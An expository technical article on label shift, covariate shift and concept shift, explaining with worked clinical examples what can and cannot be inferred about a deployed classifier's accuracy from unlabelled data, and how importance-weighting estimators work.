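# Label Shift, Covariate Shift and Concept Shift: What Can Be Known About a Deployed Classifier Without Labels

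## How deployment data can differ from training data

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Developers fit the rule to examples whose classes they already know, holding back some of the examples to measure how often it is right. This measured accuracy is a good forecast of accuracy in use only if the cases met in use come from the same population as the examples. Often they don't, and the classifier may then do worse than the forecast, better, or about the same.

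The source distribution, p(x, y), gives the probability of each combination of an input x and a label y (the true class) in the population that supplied the training and validation data. The target distribution, q(x, y), gives the same probabilities for the deployment population. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommended the term dataset shift for any difference between the two. They single out two causes. The first is biased collection, as when a survey run at a university includes too many students, or sensors that fail at different rates leave some areas over-represented. The second is a change of time or place between training and use, including deliberate changes by spammers and fraudsters.

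In deployment the inputs usually arrive without labels. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only months or years later, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A confirmed diagnosis may take a biopsy and a specialist's time. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard cycle for a system that learns as it runs, which is to predict, receive the true label and update the model, but notes that the label may arrive late or not at all. An operator who could label a random sample of target cases would count the errors in it. Without those labels, the operator has the labelled source data, the unlabelled target inputs, and a shift model, which is an assumption about which part of the joint distribution stays the same.

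### Two factorisations and three shifts

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into a product in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

In the first product, p(x) is how often an input occurs, and p(y | x), the posterior, is the probability of each class given that input. In the second, p(y) is the prevalence of a class, meaning its share of all cases, and p(x | y), the class-conditional distribution, is how often an input occurs within that class. The target distribution can be factored in the same two ways.

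In covariate shift, the input distribution changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the posterior stays the same, with q(y | x) = p(y | x). In label shift, the class proportions change, so q(y) differs from p(y), but the class-conditional distributions stay the same, with q(x | y) = p(x | y). In concept shift, the posterior changes, so q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). Concept shift is pure when the input distribution stays the same, with q(x) = p(x).

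Gama and colleagues illustrate these shifts with a news feed. A user is looking for a flat, so articles about dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles about holiday homes are not. If the news portal hires a new editor, the writing style changes but the same topics stay relevant, which is covariate shift. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, all in the old style, the class proportions change, which is label shift. If she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the articles stay the same but their relevance reverses, which is pure concept shift.

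Even when one factor stays fixed, the other quantities can change. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) considers a diagnostic model trained on a case-control study in which half the participants have a disease. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy show a certain symptom. In the study, a person with the symptom is ill with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. In a general population where 5% are ill, the same calculation gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 19%. The posterior falls even though the symptom rates among the ill and the healthy are unchanged.

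Covariate shift can also change the prevalence, because q(y) is the average of the posterior over the new inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift that changes the class shares from covariate shift that doesn't. Accuracy can change as well. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the source inputs are numbers in two clusters centred on −2 and 2, each with variance 0.5. The probability of class 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−x / 0.2)), which rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0. In the target, the clusters are centred on −1 and 1, and the posterior is the same. The best possible classifier splits at zero in both cases. If the clusters are equal in size, integrating these formulas gives this classifier an error rate of about 0.5% on the source and about 6% on the target, because many more target inputs fall near zero, where the class is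 uncertain.

| | Inputs | Prevalence | Inputs within a class | Label given input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | change | may change | usually change | fixed |
| Label shift | usually change | changes | fixed | usually changes |
| Pure concept shift | fixed | may change | usually change | changes |

### The importance weight

The whole difference between source and target fits into one function, the importance weight:

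w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y)

A case's weight, w, is how common it is in deployment (the target) relative to the source, so a case with weight 2 is twice as common in deployment. Counting each source case w times makes the source data represent the target, and a classifier's target accuracy is then the weighted share of source cases that it gets right. This works only if every combination of input and label that occurs in the target also occurs at the source, because a combination missing from the source has no examples to reweight. Tasche (2023) makes this assumption from the start in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*.

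Splitting numerator and denominator by the first factorisation gives

w(x, y) = [q(x) / p(x)] · [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Under covariate shift the second ratio equals 1, so the weight is q(x) / p(x) and depends on x alone. The second factorisation does the same for label shift: the class-conditional distributions cancel and the weight is q(y) / p(y), a single number for each class. In the case-control example the ill have weight 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and the healthy have weight 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Pure concept shift leaves only the ratio of posteriors, which varies with x and y together. Its average over the labels at any given input, with each label weighted by its source posterior, is exactly 1. (Tasche also treats a wider model in which the weight is a function of x times a function of y, which includes covariate shift and label shift as special cases.)

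### When covariate shift and label shift hold together

The weights also settle whether one change can be a covariate shift and a label shift at once. Suppose it is both. Then for every combination of x and y that occurs at the source,

q(x) / p(x) = w(x, y) = q(y) / p(y)

If an input occurs with positive probability in two different classes, the left-hand side has the same value for both, so the two classes must have the same weight. If shared inputs link all the classes, directly or through a chain of other classes, they all have a common weight c. Prevalences sum to 1 in both the source and the target, so c = 1. Then q(x, y) = p(x, y) everywhere, which means there was no shift. When classes are linked in this way, a real shift can therefore satisfy at most one of the two models. This applies to the case-control example, because both ill and healthy people can have the symptom or lack it.

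When the input determines the label, however, every label shift is also a covariate shift, because every posterior is 0 or 1 and a change of prevalence cannot alter it. The news feed nearly meets this condition. The text of an article reveals whether it concerns dwelling houses or holiday homes, so the crisis that brings more articles about dwelling houses satisfies both definitions. But a covariate shift need not be a label shift, even here. If a new editor changes the mix of articles within each class, the weight varies between articles with the same label, which cannot happen under label shift when the input determines the label.

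When only some classes overlap, whether a target can satisfy both label shift and covariate shift depends on which class proportions change. Suppose that among handwritten digits only 1 and 7 look alike. If zeros become more common and ones and sevens become rarer by the same factor, the target can satisfy both models. If ones become more common relative to sevens, it can satisfy at most one. It satisfies label shift if people write each digit as before, or covariate shift if, for example, the extra ones are all clearly written and the label probabilities for each shape stay the same.

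Concept shift, at least in its wide sense, also overlaps with label shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that posteriors can differ even when class-conditional distributions are equal. The drop from 82% to 19% was an example, and it counts as a concept shift under the bare definition, a change in p(y | x). It is not a pure concept shift, because the share of people with the symptom also fell, from 55% to 23.5%.

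### Changes that fit neither model

A real change may preserve neither conditional factor. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common cause of concept shift among borrowers. A recession could easily cause more than concept shift. In a single quarter, it may bring in applicants with lower incomes, raise the risk of default at every income, and change what a typical defaulter looks like.

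Researchers disagree about how common such mixtures are. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) thought that changes in both the marginal and the conditional factor were rarer than the simple types, and considered them impossible to solve. Gama and colleagues expected mixtures of many types to be common in practice. Neither group supports its view with a count.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) took models that predict whether a student using school software will answer the next exercise correctly, trained them on one school year and tested them on later ones, using data from 2019–2020 to 2023–2024. Every model got worse with age, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUC fell by about 0.03 for the most stable model and about 0.17 for the least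 stable. Over the same years, the share of correct answers in the data fell from 72.8% to 66.0%, so the prevalence changed. But label shift alone cannot explain the lower AUC, because AUC depends only on the scores within each class, and label shift does not change those. In the paper's title, the researchers attribute the decline to concept drift. They may be right, but comparing years does not separate a change in how students learn from a change in which students and exercises the platform serves, and the second could lower AUC even if every posterior stayed the same.

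The type of shift also depends on which features the classifier uses, as Tasche's definitions in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) make explicit. Suppose the risk of a disease at any given test result rises with age, and the target population differs from the source only in being older. If age is among the inputs, this is covariate shift. Without age, the same test result goes with a higher risk in the target than in the source, so the posterior has changed and this is no longer covariate shift.

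### The names

Tasche traces the estimation of class prevalences under label shift back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, before the current terms were in use. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He had sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, and he showed that when the statistical model is wrong, the asymptotically best weight for an observation is w(x), the ratio of the covariate's density in the population to its density in the sample. Two years later Saerens and colleagues worked out the correction for changed class frequencies. In 2009 Amos Storkey discussed covariate shift and prior probability shift together in the edited book that gave dataset shift its name. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues formally defined the types of shift, having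 found the terms used inconsistently in the literature. One of the papers they quote defines covariate shift as a change in p(y | x), which the usual definition rules out.

Their own definitions also depend on the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the label, and prior probability shift for problems in which the label causes the inputs. When the label causes the inputs, they define concept shift as a change in p(x | y) with p(y) fixed. When the two clusters moved from ±2 to ±1, each class still made up half the cases, by symmetry, and the posterior did not change, so by the equations this is covariate shift. If the class caused x, however, they would call the same change concept shift. Tasche avoids this problem by defining the shifts by equations alone, as is now usual.

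Label shift, prior probability shift and target shift are synonyms, and Tasche lists global drift as another. The meaning of concept shift is less settled. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term when both conditional distributions change while p(x) or p(y) stays fixed, whereas Webb, Lee and colleagues use it whenever a model learned from one distribution must work on data from another.

Researchers use the term "concept drift" in two main ways. Research on data streams, where examples arrive continuously, applies it to any change in the distribution over time. Gama and colleagues define it formally as a difference between the joint distributions at two moments, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses it just as broadly. Others, including Lee and colleagues, use it only for a change in p(y | x). Stream researchers who use the broad sense often distinguish real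 drift, a change in p(y | x), from virtual drift, a change in p(x), as *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* (Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira, 2021) does. Virtual drift has had other meanings. When the term appeared in 1993, it referred to changes that seem to occur because the data describe the world incompletely. Even the modern categories of real and virtual drift do not correspond to label and covariate shift. For example, the move from the case-control study to the general population changes both p(x) and p(y | x), so it is both virtual and real drift.

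### Calibration and the confusion matrix

Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. A score is calibrated if 70% of the cases that receive 0.7 belong to the class, and likewise for every other value. Saerens and colleagues note that many models, including neural networks, estimate the posterior when training succeeds, and a score equal to the posterior is calibrated. A score can also be calibrated without equaling the posterior, as when a program gives every patient the prevalence as a score and so does not distinguish between patients.

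Whether a score is calibrated depends on the population. The score of 0.82 for people with the symptom is calibrated in the case-control study but far too high in the general population. Under covariate shift, a score that was calibrated on the source population may become miscalibrated unless it equals the posterior.

For each true class, the confusion matrix lists the share of cases that receive each predicted label. Some versions use raw counts instead, which mix these rates with the prevalence. If a clinic flags everyone who has the symptom, the matrix has 90% flagged and 10% missed in the row for the ill, and 20% flagged and 80% cleared in the row for the healthy. Accuracy is the average of the two correct rates, weighted by prevalence, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% in the study and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 80.5% in the general population. The four rates are the same in both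 places because each depends only on the inputs within one class, which label shift does not change. Under covariate shift or concept shift the rates can change, and the clinic would need labels to see this directly. It can measure the share of patients it flags, 55% in the study and 23.5% in the general population, without labels.

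## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle

Suppose a classifier flags people who may have a disease. In the source data, 10% of people are ill. The classifier flags 80% of the ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy (its specificity), so it flags 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17% of people. Its accuracy is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 89%. In deployment it flags 38% of people, and the operator wants to know its accuracy there but has no labels.

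To keep the arithmetic short, let the flag be the only input, so that x has just two values, flagged and not flagged.

### One flag rate, two answers

Under label shift, the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If π is the target prevalence, then 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.38, which gives π = 40%. An outbreak could cause this shift by making many more people ill without changing how the illness looks.

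Under covariate shift, the proportion of people who are ill, among those with a flag and among those without, is the same in the target as at the source. At the source, 8 of every 17 flagged people are ill, as are 2 of every 83 people without a flag. In the target, 38% have a flag and 62% do not, so the prevalence would be 0.38 × 8/17 + 0.62 × 2/83 = 19.4%. This could happen if the clinic began to see more people with the findings that trigger a flag, and those findings carried the same risk as before.

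| Share of all people | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% | 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% | 0.38 × 8/17 = 17.9% |
| Healthy and flagged | 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% | 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% | 0.38 × 9/17 = 20.1% |
| Ill and not flagged | 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% | 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% | 0.62 × 2/83 = 1.5% |
| Healthy and not flagged | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% | 0.62 × 81/83 = 60.5% |
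| **Flagged** | 17% | 38% | 38% |
| **Prevalence** | 10% | 40% | 19.4% |
| **Accuracy** | 8 + 81 = 89% | 32 + 54 = 86% | 17.9 + 60.5 = 78.4% |
| **Flags that are correct** | 8/17 = 47% | 32/38 = 84% | 8/17 = 47% |

Both target columns fit everything the operator has seen, but they call for different decisions. If 84% of flagged people are ill, a doctor might start treatment at once, whereas at 47% a second test looks wiser. The models even disagree about whether the classifier beats a rule that never flags anyone. That rule would be 60% accurate under label shift, far below the classifier's 86%, but 80.6% accurate under covariate shift, slightly above its 78.4%. (Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which few clinics would accept.)

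The label-shift calculation extends to a population of several groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes label shift within each group and computes a group's target error as its prevalence times its miss rate, plus its healthy share times its false-alarm rate. The total error is the average across groups, weighted by their sizes in the target. Treating the whole clinic as one group gives an error of 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 14%, which matches the table.

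Without a shift model, the flag rate gives no information about accuracy. Let a be the share of flagged people in the target who are ill, and b the share of unflagged people who are ill. Accuracy is then 0.38a + 0.62(1 − b). The data don't restrict a or b, so accuracy can be 100% (a = 1, b = 0), 0% (a = 0, b = 1) or anything in between. An unchanged flag rate would be no more informative. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that the target labels given the inputs could be anything, even when identical input distributions suggest that performance has not changed.

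Reducing the input to a flag is harmless under label shift, because if the full inputs within each class keep their distribution, so does anything computed from them. Covariate shift, however, can hold for the full inputs and fail for a summary of them, as when age was missing from the inputs in the earlier disease example. Suppose half of the flagged people at the source are clear cases, 70% of whom are ill, and half are borderline cases, 24% of whom are ill, so that 47% of flagged people are ill overall. Suppose also that nothing changes among people without a flag. If all the additional flags in the target fall on clear cases, about 60% of flagged people there are ill, and accuracy is 83.2%. If they all fall on borderline cases, accuracy is 73.6%. The answer of 78.4% therefore depends on the assumption that the overall risk stays the same both among flagged people and among people without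 a flag. An operator who can see the full inputs can estimate accuracy better by using the risk at each input.

### Identifiability and sample size

A quantity is identifiable if the source distribution, the target input distribution and the shift model together leave it only one possible value. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, define the idea for statistics generally. They consider every situation the assumptions allow, each of which produces an observation and has some value of the quantity. The quantity is identifiable at an observation if it has the same value in every allowed situation that would produce that observation. Otherwise, the possible values form what they call the identification region.

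At a flag rate of 38%, the identification region for accuracy is the single value 86% under label shift, 78.4% under covariate shift, and the range from 0 to 100% if no shift model is assumed. For an operator who is sure that one of the two models holds but does not know which, the region consists of the two values 78.4% and 86%. If the flag rate had stayed at 17%, both models would give 89%, and the operator would know the accuracy without knowing which model holds. Whether accuracy is identifiable can therefore depend on the observed flag rate.

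Basse and Bojinov credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with coining the term in 1949. He wanted to distinguish problems caused by a finite sample from those that would remain with infinitely many observations. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 target cases measures the flag rate to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the source rates are exact, this makes accuracy uncertain by about 0.4 points under label shift and 1.5 points under covariate shift. With 100,000 cases, these margins are a tenth as large. But the 7.6-point gap between the two answers stays the same however many unlabelled cases the operator collects.

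Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for prediction sets, which list several plausible labels for one input. The list must include the true label for at least a chosen share of cases in every class. Listing every label would always meet this requirement but would be useless. Their proof compares two possible targets with the same inputs. In some region of the inputs, a certain class occurs in one target and never in the other. A method without target labels must treat both targets alike, so if it lists the class there often enough for the target where it occurs, its lists are needlessly long for the other. The proof allows unlimited unlabelled inputs, so the problem is one of identification. They also show that, when every class gets an equal number of target labels, the number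 needed per class to set accurate thresholds for what goes on the list grows in proportion to log K / ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the tolerance.

Identifiability does not guarantee a good estimate either. *What can be estimated?* (2019) criticises the use of "identifiable" and "estimable from data" as synonyms in causal inference, and shows that estimators of an identifiable quantity can be unstable. Suppose the classifier in the running example were much weaker, flagging 11% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Under label shift, the flag rate would still determine the prevalence exactly, but an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would move the estimated prevalence by 100 points.

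### When accuracy is identifiable for every classifier

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, if a classifier can be any function of the inputs, the target accuracy of every classifier is identifiable if and only if p(x, y), q(x) and the shift model together determine the target posterior q(y | x).

One direction is immediate. A classifier f predicts the class f(x) for input x, and the probability that this is correct is q(f(x) | x). The classifier's accuracy is the average of this probability over the target inputs:

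accuracy of f = Σₓ q(x) · q(f(x) | x)

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. The operator can observe q(x), so if the posterior is also determined, they can calculate the accuracy of any classifier.

For the other direction, suppose the posterior is not determined. With two classes, 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows.

1. At least two targets then fit the data and the shift model. They have the same input distribution q(x), but the probability of class 1 given x is r(x) in one and r′(x) in the other, and these differ on a set of inputs that occurs with positive probability.
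2. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever r(x) > r′(x) and 1 wherever r(x) < r′(x). Where the two are equal, it may predict either class.
3. Where it predicts 0, it is wrong with probability r(x) in one target and r′(x) in the other, and r(x) is larger. Where it predicts 1, it is wrong with probability 1 − r(x) or 1 − r′(x), and 1 − r(x) is larger.
4. Its error is therefore larger under r than under r′, by the average of |r(x) − r′(x)| over the target inputs, which is positive.

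The same data are consistent with two different accuracies for this classifier, so its accuracy is not identifiable. With more than two classes, at least one class is less probable under r than under r′ at each input where the posteriors differ, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The classifier can predict such a class at each of these inputs.

In the running example, illness is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift, both for flagged people (84% against 47%) and for unflagged people (13% against 2.4%). The classifier in the proof therefore predicts "healthy" for everyone, which gives the accuracies found above, 60% under label shift and 80.6% under covariate shift.

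Garg and colleagues summarise the result as showing that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the optimal predictor, but it can be harder. Identifying the most accurate classifier requires knowing only which class is most probable at each input, whereas the accuracies of all classifiers depend on the probabilities themselves.

Covariate shift assumes that the target posterior equals the source posterior, so it meets the condition as long as every target input can also occur at the source. Label shift meets it when the target class proportions can be determined from the target inputs. With two classes, this requires only that the classes have different input distributions. Bayes' rule then gives the target posterior.

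### What a single classifier needs

The proposition concerns all classifiers at once, and its proof uses a classifier chosen to show the difference between two targets. An operator usually cares about one particular classifier, whose accuracy may be identifiable under weaker assumptions.

The simplest case is a classifier that gives everyone the same label. One that labels everyone healthy is right about exactly the healthy people, so its accuracy is 1 minus the prevalence. If a reliable survey found that 40% of the target population was ill, the classifier's accuracy would be 60%, whatever the posterior at each input.

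The same survey would not determine the classifier's accuracy in the running example. At best, all of the 38% who are flagged are ill and the classifier misses only 2% of the population, for an accuracy of 98%. At worst, no flagged person is ill, so the 40% who are ill are all among the 62% without a flag, and the classifier is right only about the remaining 22%. Basse and Bojinov discuss the general problem of what can be learned about the joint distribution of two quantities, here the flag and the illness, when only their separate distributions are known.

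The operator could work out the accuracy by assuming only that this classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flag rate then gives the prevalence, and hence the accuracy of 86%. This assumption need not determine the posterior at each full input, because different people within each class could be flagged as long as the share flagged stayed the same. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, say both 90%, accuracy would be 90% at any prevalence, and the operator would not need the target inputs.

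### No method works for every kind of shift

As a corollary, Garg and colleagues show that no method of estimating accuracy can be right under every kind of shift if the classifier may be arbitrary. A method can use only the source distribution and the target inputs. If these are the same for two targets, the method must give the same estimate for both, even if the accuracies differ. In the running example, an estimate of 86% is wrong under covariate shift, an estimate of 78.4% is wrong under label shift, and an estimate halfway between them is off by 3.8 points under either. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence-based method they propose in the same paper must also fail on some shifts.

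They illustrate the corollary with inputs that lie along a line. In the source data, the inputs of the two classes form bell curves with the same spread but different centres. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves in different proportions. Label shift could produce this mixture by changing the class proportions. Covariate shift could also produce it, if inputs near one centre became more common while the probability of each class at every input stayed the same. An operator who sees only the new mixture cannot tell which shift occurred, and the two generally imply different error rates.

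Garg and colleagues' claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. Their derivation has a sign error, and correcting it shows that the rates are equal for some classifiers. When the classes are equally common at the source, one of these is the most accurate classifier at the source, which splits the line midway between the two centres. The corollary still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the answers differ. The corrected formula also shows that the difference between the rates shrinks as the curves move apart. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a label shift is also a covariate shift when the input determines the label.

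### Impossibility results for learning

Researchers had studied when one can learn a classifier that works well in the target, given labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, before Garg and colleagues asked when one can measure a classifier's accuracy there. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the input distributions are similar, that some classifier in the family considered has a low error in both populations, and that covariate shift holds. Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough. The paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

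One construction places source and target inputs at alternating points along a line. If the points are dense enough, any interval contains nearly the same share of the source inputs as of the target inputs, so a classifier that splits the line at a cutoff can barely distinguish the two distributions. Every source point has label 0, while the target points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Both cases satisfy covariate shift because the populations share no input at which their posteriors could differ. Any classifier's error rates on the target in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however large the sample.

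This agrees with Garg and colleagues' proposition. Covariate shift determines the target posterior only at inputs that can occur at the source, and here no target input can. Accuracy is not identifiable either, since a classifier that always predicts 0 could be right about every target case or none.

Ben-David and colleagues note that one could give every target point a very small probability at the source without changing what their examples demonstrate. If the target points together make up one in a million source cases, covariate shift makes their labels identifiable from the source distribution, but a learner with 10,000 labelled source cases will almost certainly have seen none of them. Ben-David and Urner later showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of examples required can grow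 without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

Another pair of examples shows that reweighting the source cases to represent the target can help or hurt. With the examples' parameter set to 0.1, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The learner must choose a cutoff and predict 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cutoff on the source data is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong. Reweighting leaves only the source cases above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the cutoff moves to 1. The learner has the same data whether the target labels are 1, as they must be under covariate shift, or 0, but reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0 in the first case and raises it from 0 to 100% in the second.

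The earlier positive result also bounds the change in accuracy. For every classifier in the family, the source and target error rates differ by at most λ + d. Here d is the distance between the input distributions, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any classifier in the family achieves, so it depends on the target labels. With the flag as the only input, d is twice the change in the flag rate, or 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. If label shift holds, λ is 0.11 + 0.14 = 0.25. Even an operator who knew λ would learn from this bound only that the error rate had changed by at most 67 percentage points, so accuracy was at least 22%.

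### Three questions about a deployed classifier

Operators can ask whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has changed, and by how much. Answering the first question requires no shift model, only representative samples of source and target inputs. A rise in the flag rate from 17% to 38% among 1,000 target cases is far too large to be chance. An unchanged flag rate would be weaker evidence that the inputs are the same, since they could have changed without affecting it.

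A change in the inputs does not imply a loss of accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) used target labels to measure how the accuracy of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, changed on 14 datasets. With 1,280 cases per dataset, the paper classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, a drop too large to attribute to sampling noise. In one dataset, built from 1994 census records, the source data covered men and the target data covered women, and accuracy in predicting income was 9.5 points higher on the target. The paper attributes this to a covariate shift towards cases that were easier to classify. A different share of high earners among women could also have contributed, and the rise in accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two effects.

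Accuracy can also change while the input distribution stays the same, as in pure concept shift, and then no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the change. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, therefore take on a narrower task. Their monitor should raise an alarm when the inputs have changed and the model performs worse on them, and stay silent when the inputs have changed harmlessly. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labelling. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats the question as a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's average loss too far above its normal level. A test that only compares inputs has a different null hypothesis, that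 the input distribution is unchanged, and rejecting it does not by itself show whether the loss has changed.

It can be easier to tell whether accuracy has changed than by how much. In the running example, accuracy is below 89% under both label shift and covariate shift, so an operator who is sure that one of them holds for the flag can conclude that accuracy has fallen. It falls by 3 points under label shift and 10.6 points under covariate shift, so the operator has to choose between them to give a single figure.

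The data may help little with that choice. Tasche notes that, under his general assumptions, data without target labels cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports a similar limit for a harder problem, in which even source labels are available only for selected cases, such as a lender's accepted applicants. The paper lists assumptions that make the target error identifiable, but the data cannot directly test two of them and can only partly test a third.

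A few target labels can help distinguish label shift from covariate shift when even unlimited unlabelled data cannot. If the clinic confirms the diagnosis of 30 randomly chosen flagged people, about 25 should be ill under label shift and about 14 under covariate shift. A count near either number would favour that explanation over the other, though a different kind of shift could produce the same count.

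## Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the target has the same posterior as the source, so the target accuracy of every classifier is identifiable as long as every target input can also occur at the source.

The covariate shift assumption is safest when selection into the source data depended only on the recorded inputs. Suppose 20% of a population is over 65, and a health survey invites 2% of this group and 1% of everyone else. If everyone accepts, a third of the participants are over 65. The survey over-represents older people but does not change the risk of disease at each age, so if age is among the inputs, the move from survey to population is a covariate shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the importance weight as the overall chance of selection divided by the chance of selection at that input. The overall chance here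 is 1.2%, so the weight is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 for people over 65 and 1.2 / 1 = 1.2 for everyone else.

Without such a design, assuming covariate shift is a judgement about the world. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives driving in a new city as an example. The assumption is plausible there because a picture of a stop sign shows a stop sign in any city, but it is less plausible for loans in a recession.

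### Two ways to calculate the same accuracy

Under covariate shift, the source posterior can stand in for the target posterior in the earlier formula for accuracy:

accuracy of f = Σₓ q(x) · p(f(x) | x)

An operator can therefore fit a model of the posterior to the labelled source data, evaluate it at each of m target inputs, and average the results. With a hat to mark an estimate, this gives

averaging estimator = (1/m) Σⱼ p̂(f(xⱼ) | xⱼ)

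Some confidence-based accuracy estimators take the same average with the classifier's own scores in place of p̂.

Multiplying and dividing each term of the accuracy by p(x) leads to another estimator:

accuracy of f = Σₓ p(x) · p(f(x) | x) · [q(x) / p(x)]

The product p(x) · p(f(x) | x) is the probability that a source case has input x and that the classifier gets it right. The operator can thus give each of n labelled source cases the weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x) and add up the weights of the cases that the classifier gets right:

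reweighting estimator = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The last factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the running example, flagged people have weight 0.38 / 0.17 = 2.24 and unflagged people have weight 0.62 / 0.83 = 0.75. The classifier is right about the 8% of source cases who are ill and flagged and the 81% who are healthy and unflagged. Its target accuracy is therefore 0.08 × 0.38/0.17 + 0.81 × 0.62/0.83 = 78.4%, the same as the figure from averaging the posteriors.

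Both estimators can also estimate prevalence if "belongs to the class" replaces "the prediction is correct". Averaging the posteriors or reweighting the source labels gives 19.4% ill. Counting the flags would give 38%, since more than half of the flagged people are healthy. Tasche suggests using the reweighted labels to check the averaged posteriors, which is useful because one estimator depends on a model of the weights and the other on a model of the posterior. The check cannot test whether covariate shift holds, because both estimators assume it.

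The same weights help to choose between models before deployment. Ordinary cross-validation trains a model repeatedly, leaving out some source cases each time, and measures the error on those cases. Kimura and Hino show that multiplying each of these errors by w(x) gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on the target.

### Estimating the weights

Estimating q(x) and p(x) separately and dividing one by the other tends to work badly when the inputs have many features, because estimating a density then requires a lot of data. *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2009) therefore recommends estimating the ratio directly, which requires only unlabelled inputs from both populations.

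One direct method trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) traces this idea to a 1998 paper by Qin. Let η(x) be the probability that a case with input x, drawn from the pooled inputs, comes from the target. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = (m / n) · q(x) / p(x)

where the pool contains m target inputs and n source inputs. Multiplying the odds by n / m gives the weight. If the clinic pools 1,000 inputs from each population, 380 of the 550 flagged cases come from the target. The odds are 380 / 170 = 2.24, which is the weight found above.

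This method needs accurate probabilities, especially where the populations are easy to tell apart. With equal samples, η = 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and η = 0.995 gives 199, so an error of half a percentage point roughly doubles the weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns of this sensitivity to calibration. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of features, gives the right ratio if the two input distributions belong to the same exponential family. Two normal distributions with the same spread but different centres are an example. The paper also proves guarantees for the resulting estimates if the largest weights are capped.

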